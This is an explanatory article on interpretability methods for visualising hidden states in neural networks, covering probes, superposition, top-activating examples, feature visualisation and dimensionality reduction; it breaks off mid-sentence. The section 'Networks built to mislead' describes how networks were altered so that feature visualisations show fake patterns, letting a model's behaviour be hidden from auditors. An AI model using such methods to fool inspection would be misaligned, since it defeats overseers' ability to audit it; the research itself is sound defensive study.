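# Interpretability methods for visualising hidden states in neural networks

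## What is a hidden state, and why try to picture it?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It does this through a series of numerical steps called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The lists between the input and the output are the network's hidden states. Visualisation methods turn these lists into something a person can look at or read, such as a map, an image or coloured text.

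Researchers study hidden states because a model's outputs do not fully show how it produced them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give identical answers while one relies on features that hold up in new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts. Testing their answers will not distinguish them until the shortcut fails, but their hidden states may differ long before that. A researcher with access to a model can record every number in its hidden states, which no one can do with a brain, but the numbers come without labels.

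### From input to hidden state

A layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. If a unit with the weights 1 and −2 receives the numbers 3 and 1, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the unit's value is 1. If it receives 1 and 1, the sum is −1 and the value is 0. A large model has billions of weights. Training adjusts them until the outputs come close to the desired ones, and nobody assigns a meaning to a unit at any point.

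The hidden state at a layer is the vector of values that the layer's units take for one input. Many papers call this vector an activation vector and the units neurons. A language model has many hidden states for a single text, because it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token position at every layer.

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the vectors at one position have an unusually simple relation to each other. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a single running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (a vector the model looks up for that token) and to which each layer adds its result. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each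 position separately. If r is the residual stream after a given layer, a the output of attention and m the output of the MLP, then

r (new) = r (old) + a + m.

The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Finding the Words to Say* (Alammar, 2021) illustrates this step with small GPT-2 models, which have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are the model's candidates for the next word.

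To study hidden states, a researcher runs the network on a set of inputs and stacks the vectors into a table. This table is the activation matrix, A. It has one row for each input or token and one column for each unit. A thousand tokens from a layer with 4,000 units already give four million numbers, so an invented matrix with five tokens and four units will have to stand in for the real thing:

| Token | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
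|---|---|---|---|---|
| loan | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| debt | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| lake | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| bank | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The row for "loan" is twice the row for "debt", and "lake" is twice "river". The row for "bank" is exactly "debt" plus "river", which suits a word that can mean a lender or the edge of a river. (In a real sentence the surrounding words would usually push the vector towards one of the two senses.)

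A reader has to compare several columns at once to see that "bank" combines two patterns. Unit 1 has the value 2 for both "bank" and "debt", so someone who looked only at unit 1 would group those words together. Someone who looked only at unit 4 would group "bank" with "river" instead, because both have the value 3.

### Why single units are often hard to read

The toy matrix is easier to interpret than a real one because units 1 and 2 respond only to words about money, and units 3 and 4 only to words about water. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of arrangement as ideal, since an image classifier would be easy to understand if each neuron fired only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Many real units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such units polysemantic. Suppose the toy network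 had a fifth unit whose value was the sum of units 1 and 4. Its values would be 4 for "loan", 2 for "debt", 3 for "river", 6 for "lake" and 5 for "bank". Its three strongest tokens would be "lake", "bank" and "loan", so a reader could not identify a single thing that the unit detects.

The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions units in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice. It also reports that when GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, a smaller language model, the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2 per cent. That figure is a rough guide at best, because it depends on how well GPT-4 writes descriptions as well as on the neurons.

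Nothing in the architecture encourages a single coordinate of the residual stream to line up with a concept, either. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that connects to it in the same way, the model would behave exactly as before. The coordinates are therefore arbitrary, which Elhage and colleagues describe as having no privileged basis. The units inside an MLP are different because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately, which ties the computation to those particular axes.

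Recent experiments support this, though they have also narrowed the case against single units over the past few years. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the open model Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units behind its choice between singular and plural verbs ("The parents are", not "is"). They fixed all the other units at their average values and checked whether the model's preference remained. About 200 neurons inside the MLPs were enough to preserve it almost perfectly. That is about as few units as are needed when using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to break hidden states into more readable parts.

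*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a unit's top examples can make it look more coherent than it is across its whole range of activity. In Gemma 3 4B, the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly form about as coherent a group as those for a learned feature, but coherence fell noticeably when the researchers drew inputs from the neuron's whole range. Neurons also did badly on narrow concepts. For a set of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best learned feature had the phrase in its strongest example 75.6 per cent of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

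### Concepts as directions

Columns can mislead when read one at a time, so the next step is to read them in combination. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of hidden states that may stand for a concept. In the toy matrix, (2,1,0,0) can serve as a money direction and (0,0,1,3) as a water direction. To measure how much of a direction a hidden state contains, we multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, add the products (this sum is the dot product) and divide by the direction's squared length. For "bank", the money direction gives (2×2 + 1×1)/5 = 1 and the water direction gives (1×1 + 3×3)/10 = 1. For "loan", the results are 2 and 0. The calculation shows that "bank" carries both meanings, which no single column showed. The directions were obvious from this table, but in a real matrix they have to be found with factorisation methods.

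The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks in general store concepts this way. Part of its appeal comes from older work on word vectors, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". But the results depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one benchmark and fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one.

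The usual tool for modern networks is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a labelled property, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the units can predict the property, but not that the network uses this information.

A probe's result also depends heavily on the label. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish white stones from black ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while those trained to distinguish "my" stones from "yours" reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. The first result alone would suggest that the model doesn't encode the stones linearly, but it does so from the point of view of the player to move.

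Directions could also explain why some units are polysemantic. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, the dot product is 1 with its own direction and −0.5 with each of the other two. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the concept that is present gives a nonzero value. When two concepts are present, also at strength 1, each gives only 0.5, and when all three are present they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works as long as few concepts are active at a time. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this on a large scale and represent many more features than they have dimensions. Each unit would then take part in many features, which would make it polysemantic.

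*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can store can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when each feature must stay accessible to a linear read-out. It is less certain that superposition causes the polysemantic units in large models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which such units appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

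This is best treated as a working hypothesis. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, several models place numbers on a spiral when they add, and a recurrent network encoded a token's position in nested layers like those of an onion. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers state the claim for one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset, which seems right. In practice, a method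 that can return only straight directions will describe a circle as two directions, and its user may never discover the circle.

### A short history of the pictures

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in artificial sentences. Such a network takes in one word at a time and feeds its hidden state back in at the next step. The network had 70 hidden units, too many to view its states directly, and Elman saw no guarantee that the interesting dimensions would match the units, so he plotted the states along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. On one of these plots, the paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" stay apart until the main verb, after which it no longer matters whether the subject is singular or plural.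 Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied image networks. They set every activation in a layer to zero except one, then ran the network's operations in reverse to see which pattern of pixels that activation corresponded to. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, worked on text and coloured each character by the value of a single memory cell. One cell counted down the length of a line, and another stayed on inside quotation marks, even across a quotation of about 230 characters. Alammar (2021), in *Ecco*, put several visualisation methods into one software library for transformers and advised using a picture as the start of a testable hypothesis.

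### Neighbouring fields and kinds of display

Two other fields work on closely related problems. Explainable AI develops ways to explain a model's outputs to people, often through attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed. Topic modelling also starts with a large table of numbers, typically counts of which words occur together, and uses it to look for recurring themes in a collection of documents.

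There are a few kinds of display, and the toy matrix can illustrate most of them. Coloured text would shade each of the five words by the value of one unit. A flat map would draw the words as points, with "loan" and "debt" on one line from the origin, "river" and "lake" on another, and "bank" between the two. A table of factors would list the money and water patterns and how much of each pattern a word contains. For a language model, a lens turns a hidden state into a ranked list of vocabulary words, and a second model can describe the state in a sentence. For an image network, the display may be a synthetic picture that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible.

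## How do you find out what a single hidden unit responds to?

A single unit is the easiest part of a hidden state to study because its values already form one column of the activation matrix. A researcher can print those values next to the input, sort the inputs by them, or synthesise an input that maximises the unit's value. It is harder to judge how far to trust the results, and tests so far have mostly given reasons for caution.

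### Colouring text by one unit's value

To colour a text, we pick a unit, run the text through the network and shade each token according to the unit's value there. For unit 4 of the toy matrix, "loan" and "debt" would stay white, "river" and "bank" would be pale blue, and "lake" would be dark blue.

The memory cells that Karpathy and colleagues coloured belong to an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a running store of numbers alongside its hidden state and uses learned gates to control what enters and leaves the store. The stored values have no fixed limits, so the researchers passed each one through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 (red) to +1 (blue). A stored value of 1 becomes 0.76 and a value of 3 becomes 0.995, so all values above 3 look practically the same shade of blue.

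The networks had learned from *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. In the coloured text, some cells activated inside comments and strings, and others activated more strongly as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell is the most surprising because it tracked a quotation of more than 200 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

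Coloured text also shows how a unit's value changes as the text goes on, which a list of examples cannot do. For the line-length cell, a list of the strongest inputs would contain only the first characters of lines, and would not show that the cell keeps count.

The main drawback of this method is that a person has to inspect each unit. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) point out that the judgement is subjective, that nobody can inspect a whole network this way, and that the method misses concepts spread over a group of units. Researchers therefore shortlist units, for example those with unusually high or low variance, so the units in published pictures are not a random sample.

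Ming and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding hidden memories of recurrent neural networks*, found that each word changes nearly all the units in a recurrent network and that one unit may respond to many words. Their interactive tool, RNNVis, therefore works with groups. It estimates each unit's expected response to a word, which is the average change in the unit's value when the network reads that word after different preceding text. It then clusters units and words jointly, putting units with similar responses in one group and the words they respond to in another. RNNVis displays each group of units as a block of small squares and each group of words as a word cloud, with lines between them showing the strength and sign of the connection. Factorisation methods instead give each unit a weight in every group.

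In a network for judging Yelp reviews, the word clouds separated positive words from negative ones. RNNVis also displays the response to a single sentence. The word "though" had a larger effect in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than in the same sentence with its halves swapped, a difference that the averages would have hidden.

Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019), in *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, doubted that viewers can learn much from raw values about how information flows through a network. They trained a linear classifier for each kind of hidden state in an LSTM to predict the next word, then displayed the predictions instead. They measured each classifier's perplexity, which is its uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. For the final output state, perplexity was 70, against 66.5 for the network itself. For the memory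 cells of the same layer, perplexity was several orders of magnitude higher. This is compatible with what Karpathy and colleagues saw, since a cell that tracks an open quotation mark can matter many words later without helping to predict the next one.

Some newer displays do not show unit values. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026), a teaching application, shows how a transformer splits text into tokens and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. This suits its audience of school and university students but does not help to interpret a unit.

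### Heat maps and very large activations

A heat map shows a grid of values as colours. For one unit of the residual stream, the rows can be layers and the columns tokens, so a reader can see at which layer the unit becomes active and for which token. For one layer, the rows can be tokens and the columns units, so the heat map shows the layer's activation matrix.

A whole model can fit into one image. An image of Llama 2 7B, an open language model with 32 layers, shows the attention patterns on the left and 64 strips on the right, which alternate between the residual stream and the units inside the MLPs. The residual stream has 4,096 coordinates but the image is only 1,000 pixels wide, so each pixel covers several units and shows the colour of the largest value among them. The image gives an impression of the model's layout but is too coarse to show individual units.

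Any heat map needs to handle large values carefully, because a few values in language models are enormous. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at a middle layer of the same Llama model while it processed a short sentence. At most four of about 40,000 values were exceptionally large. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2. The exceptionally large values appeared only in units 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

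If a heat map spreads 256 shades evenly between 0 and 2,622, each shade covers a range of about 10. The hundredth-largest value in this layer was 10.6, so only about a hundred of the 40,000 cells would differ from the background. The map would show a few bright dots on a blank background and hide the large relative differences among the other values.

The simplest remedy is to cap the colour scale, for instance at 1.1, since 99 per cent of the values in this layer were below that. The four extreme values then have the same colour as a value of 1.2, and the rest of the map becomes visible. A logarithmic scale shrinks the gaps between values but keeps their order. Z-normalisation treats each unit separately by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Sajjad and colleagues recommend it before training probes because the spread of values differs greatly between layers.

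Z-normalisation keeps a unit with an extreme value from obscuring its neighbours. If a unit has the value 2,600 at one token and 0 at nine others, its mean is 260 and its standard deviation 780, so the scores become 3 and −0.33. However, small differences among the nine ordinary tokens would now be too faint to see. Z-normalisation can also make noise look like a pattern in a unit that hardly varies, because it divides by a tiny standard deviation. It therefore helps to look at the same data with and without rescaling.

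The model depends on these very large values. When Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero caused no drop. Replacing the very large values with their averages left accuracy at 68.94 per cent, so how they vary from text to text hardly matters. A bright spot at unit 1415 therefore reflects a real feature of the model but carries almost no information about the sentence. Sun and colleagues compare the values to bias terms, the constants that a network adds whatever the input. They also found that attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that carry these values.

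In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced very large activations to a single coordinate in the input to one particular MLP. The coordinate's position is fixed for a given model, and when its value is extreme enough, the MLP's output contains the very large activations. This single unit has an unusually clear role, which a search for meaningful words would probably have missed.

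### Listing the inputs that excite a unit most

Colouring covers only a handful of texts. To cover more, we can run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the unit's value and read the top ten or twenty. For unit 4 of the toy matrix, "lake" comes first and "river" and "bank" tie for second, so a reader would probably call unit 4 a water unit.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether labels based on the sentences that most strongly activate a unit stay the same across datasets. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once. For each sentence, they kept the final hidden state of a special marker at its start, a vector with 768 units. Among Quora questions, those that most strongly activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages,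 the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each list was coherent but suggested a different meaning for the unit.

To see whether this was common, two annotators read each group of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or chosen at random.

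| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Top examples have something in common far more often than random sentences do. But each unit produced 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets, and random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units, produced patterns just as well. A clear theme in a unit's top-ten list is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a special role.

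Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The far end of a direction therefore lies in a different region for each dataset. Differences between annotators also contributed, with one finding 56 patterns per hundred directions and another finding 160.

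Some units track the same word in every dataset, but most that appear to track a word do so in only one. The researchers divided the sentences of each dataset into five bands by a unit's value and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. By chance, this would happen for 1.7 per cent of unit-word pairs. It happened for 23 to 30 per cent within a single dataset and for 1.9 per cent in all four datasets at once, far more than chance would produce across all four.

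The units in the experiment were coordinates of a transformer's final hidden state. These coordinates are arbitrary, so it is not very surprising that they behaved like random directions. The result may not hold for units inside an MLP, but the advice to repeat the search on several datasets applies to both.

Researchers have also tried to rely less on reading through lists of a unit's top sentences. Sajjad and colleagues describe one method that breaks these sentences into words and phrases, builds artificial sentences around each phrase and measures which of them activates the unit most. The artificial sentences are often ungrammatical, so the unit may be responding to the repetition in them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports on graphs that summarise the token sequences in a unit's top examples. These graphs predicted the unit's activity well in early layers but gradually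 worse in later ones.

Researchers can also test a proposed description of a unit on new text. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. If the description is right, the first set should activate the unit more. A description that is too narrow can still pass this test. For example, if a unit responded to every quoted phrase, the description "song titles" would pass because sentences about song titles would activate the unit and unrelated ones would not. The paper therefore includes a second test, in which a model sees a sentence that activates the unit and has to choose the right description out of five. If that sentence quoted a politician, "song titles" would not fit it, which would show that the description is incomplete.

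### Synthesising an image that excites a unit

A dataset may not contain the input that a unit responds to most. Feature visualisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, creates such an input. In image networks, the unit is usually a channel, a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. The unit's value is the detector's average output over all positions.

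The network's weights stay fixed while the procedure changes the image. Let a(x) be the unit's value for an image x, R(x) a regularisation penalty on unwanted properties of the image and λ the strength of that penalty. The goal is

x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λR(x).

The procedure usually starts from random noise and repeats one step, called gradient ascent:

x (new) = x (old) + η (∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x).

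The gradient ∂a/∂x contains one number for each pixel value, which is how fast the unit's value would rise if that pixel value rose slightly. The step size is η.

For example, suppose a ReLU unit has a two-pixel input image and weights 1 and −2, and the penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, with λ = 0.5. At the image (1, 0), the unit's value is 1. Subtracting the penalty's contribution, (1, 0), from the unit's gradient, (1, −2), gives (0, −2), so a step with η = 0.1 changes the image to (1, −0.2) and raises the unit's value to 1.4. Further steps approach (1, −2), where the unit's value is 5 and the two terms balance. Without the penalty, the pixel values would grow in magnitude without limit.

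The result also depends on the starting point. At (1, 1) the weighted sum is negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and the unit's gradient is zero. Only the penalty acts, and the image fades away without activating the unit. Even when the procedure succeeds, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that it can be expected to find only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve.

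Without good regularisation, the result tends to look like noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. The gradient adjusts each one separately, and a(x) has no term that favours smooth shapes. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that a small change in any one of them changes the unit's value by 0.01 times as much. Moving every pixel value by 0.01 in the favourable direction then raises the unit's value by about 15, while a person sees only faint static. The static does excite the unit, but it doesn't resemble anything in a photograph.

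Researchers have several ways to suppress static in the generated image. *SALVE* (2025) penalises both large pixel values and total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It also transforms the image at random before each step. Jitter, a common transformation, shifts the image by a few pixels. A pattern that activates the unit only in one exact position loses its effect after the shift, so over many steps the procedure favours patterns that activate the unit in slightly different positions.

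Frequency constraints treat the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels. Fine static consists of high-frequency waves, which the procedure can dampen directly. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes a stricter version, MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave to that of a typical photograph and optimises only how the waves line up. A learned prior restricts the search further, to the outputs of a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. The resulting pictures look much more natural, but *VITAL* points out that it is unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

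All of these constraints affect what the unit appears to respond to, as well as how the image looks. Activation atlases, which arrange many synthesised images on a flat map, have the same problem. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method to image generators. The generator first produces an image with the chosen feature turned up, and that image is then optimised for 100 steps. The researchers compare the result with dataset examples by eye, because there is still no accepted measure of how interpretable a picture is to people.

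A higher activation does not necessarily mean that an image better shows what a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualisation to a model of brain responses and looked for images that excite the region associated with faces. Across several starting points, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing a representative image by inspection, which gives a better illustration but also lets researchers pick the image that best fits their expectations.

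Gradient ascent has a different problem with text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Sajjad and colleagues describe a workaround that replaces each word with a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, which the procedure can adjust gradually. Listing real examples is simpler for language models.

### Do synthesised images help people predict a unit?

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images for a unit in Inception V1, an image classifier, and predicted which of two new photographs would excite the unit more. The references were either synthesised images or the photographs that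 excited the unit most. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's response range, which made the task as easy as possible.

Synthesised images were informative about the units, but photographs, the simple baseline, were more informative. Ten participants answered correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthesised images, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. With photographs they reached 92 per cent, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than laypeople. When participants saw only one reference image, they scored 65 per cent with synthesised images and 73 per cent with photographs.

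Defenders of feature visualisation could argue that this task favours photographs, because the new images are photographs too, and that synthesised images have a different purpose. If a unit's top photographs all showed dogs, for example, only a synthesised image could reveal whether the unit responds to the whole face or just the eye. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this second argument. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, each with a square patch hiding a different part. The patch reduced the unit's value as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

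Of the 323 online participants, those who saw synthesised images were right 67 per cent of the time, but those who saw no reference images were still right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because some patches hid an obviously important part of the photograph. Participants who saw other kinds of reference, including ordinary photographs and a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, were right 66 to 67 per cent of the time. Synthesised images therefore showed no advantage over the other kinds of reference, even though the task was designed to reveal one.

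The weak results came from Inception V1, an old network, but larger and more recent networks were no easier to interpret in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). The study repeated the first kind of task with nine networks and 767 units, and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did in every network where the study compared them. With photographs, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time, but their scores fell sharply when the new images produced less extreme activations in the unit.

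Synthesised images improved for one network, which had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes in the input. This supports the explanation of the noise given above, because gradient ascent can find fewer meaningless patterns that activate the units of such a network. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for this network.

### Networks built to mislead

The human studies measured how useful feature visualisations are on average. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network that behaved normally while its feature visualisations showed something completely different.

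Geirhos and colleagues use the fact that a synthesised image is easy to tell from a photograph at every stage, from the initial noise to the final result. Suppose the original network has one unit for feathers and another for doughnuts. They add a small classifier that separates photographs from synthesised images, and a new unit that uses the classifier's output to copy the feather unit for photographs and the doughnut unit for synthesised images. Visualising the new unit therefore produces a doughnut, although on photographs the unit responds only to feathers.

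When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, they could swap the visualisations around or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method needed no classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added a component that stays at zero until the unit's value exceeds the range photographs produce. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then looked nearly the same, and accuracy did not change.

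This matters for auditing, since a company could in principle hide what a model does from an inspector who relies on such pictures. But it is weak evidence about ordinary networks, which nobody has altered to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception V1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a synthesised image of a class, such as cats, with those produced by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So although the synthesised image of a cat activated the cat unit, the network processed it largely differently from a photograph of a cat.

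They also proved that a function's highest and lowest points give very little information about the rest of it. For example, two units might each take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. The first unit's value equals the input, while the second stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.99 and then rises steeply to 1. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so a perfect visualisation of these extremes would be identical for both. Yet at an input of 0.9, the first unit has the value 0.9 and the second has the value 0. Without strong knowledge about the function, no method that uses only the two extremes can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between the highest and lowest values.

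The proof concerns what feature visualisation can guarantee, so it does not contradict the 82 per cent that Borowski and colleagues measured. Trained networks are not the worst possible functions, and a picture can be informative on average without being reliable for any particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues regard feature visualisation as useful for exploration but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend combining it with dataset examples, although they note that an adversary can manipulate those too. The comparison of activations is more worrying for everyday use, although it covered only the last layer of one network and one standard way of making the images.

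Because maximisation produces poor pictures, VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, uses the activations of real images instead. It collects real images that activate the unit and records how their activations are distributed in several layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. For units in the middle of the network, it also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, so that the picture for a unit that responds to beaks doesn't include the grass behind many photographs of birds.

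VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than those of earlier methods. For ResNet-50, a separate image classifier recognised the intended class in 66.6 per cent of them, compared with 12.9 per cent for MACO and 69.1 per cent for real photographs. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's pictures higher, and their free descriptions came closer to the true class. But the study compared VITAL with other ways of synthesising images, so it did not test whether VITAL's pictures help people predict a unit's responses better than photographs do.

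VITAL would probably also score well on the activation comparison that Geirhos and colleagues propose, but a good score would mean less than usual because VITAL optimises for something very similar. VITAL starts from real images that excite the unit, so if an image unit behaved like BERT's unit 221, VITAL could still produce a different picture from every dataset.

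## How can thousands of dimensions be drawn on a flat map?

The displays in the previous section show one unit at a time, but networks seem to spread many concepts over many units. A flat map uses every column of the activation matrix. It reduces each hidden state to two or three coordinates and plots it as a point, so a reader can look for groups, curves and outliers among thousands of states. Any such projection loses information, and the most common methods, principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP, differ in what they keep.

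### PCA keeps the largest differences

PCA finds the straight line along which the states differ most. We first centre the activation matrix by subtracting each unit's average from its column, which puts the average state at zero. For any direction v of length 1, a state's score is the dot product of its centred row with v. PCA picks the v with the largest sum of squared scores, which also minimises the sum of squared distances between the states and the line. Each later axis is the best direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. PCA is one of several ways to factorise the matrix.

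In the toy matrix, the averages of the four units are 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 2.4, so centring turns the row for "bank" from (2, 1, 1, 3) into (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The first axis is roughly (−0.49, −0.24, 0.27, 0.80), with negative weights for the money units and positive weights for the water units. The score for "bank" on this axis is therefore 0.4 × (−0.49) + 0.2 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 0.27 + 0.6 × 0.80, or about 0.3.

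| Token | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| loan | −3.6 | 0.9 |
| debt | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| bank | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| river | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| lake | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The squared scores on the first axis add up to about 38. The squares of all the numbers in the centred matrix add up to 42, so this axis accounts for about 91 per cent of the variance. The second axis accounts for the other 9 per cent, leaving none for a third, because every row mixes just two patterns.

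The first axis runs from money to water, and "bank" lands near zero even though it contains both patterns. A state with an average amount of each would land exactly at zero, and an invented word with half the values of "river", (0, 0, 0.5, 1.5), would score 0.2. A reader could not tell these three apart from this axis alone. On the second axis, which roughly measures the total amount of both patterns, "bank" scores 0.7 and the invented word scores −2.0. An axis with little variance can therefore show an important difference between states.

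PCA has no random seed, but the plot depends on how the data is prepared. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) skips centring to keep the origin in place. Without centring, "bank" would score 3.6 on the first axis of the toy matrix, "loan" 1.0 and "lake" 6.2. The paper also plots all 15 pairs of the first six axes, which helps reveal patterns that the first two don't show. Very large activations can also distort the plot, because PCA chooses its axes using squared scores. The first axis may then do little more than mark the few tokens with extreme values.

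Two axes usually hold much less of the variance in a real model. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) maps the hidden states of language models during arithmetic, and there the two axes held 18 per cent. The PCA plot showed only rough groups of digits, while t-SNE and UMAP also showed layers within each group that depended on carrying. *The Shape of Addition* interprets this as a sign that the structure is curved. That may be right, but ten unrelated straight directions with equal variance would also leave only 20 per cent for the first two axes.

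### t-SNE and UMAP keep neighbours

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that tries to keep neighbours together. It first turns distances into probabilities. If d(i,j) is the distance between states i and j in the full space, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σ²) / the sum of the same expression over all the other states.

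Each state has its own width σ. The user sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the program adjusts each σ to match it. A state with 30 equally likely neighbours and no others would have a perplexity of 30. Typical settings are between 5 and 50.

The program then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over all pairs, which gives p(i,j). For the points on the map, it computes similar probabilities q(i,j), but in proportion to 1/(1 + e²), where e is the distance on the map. This function falls off much more slowly than the one for the full space, which leaves room to push dissimilar points far apart. Starting from an initial layout, the program moves the points step by step to reduce

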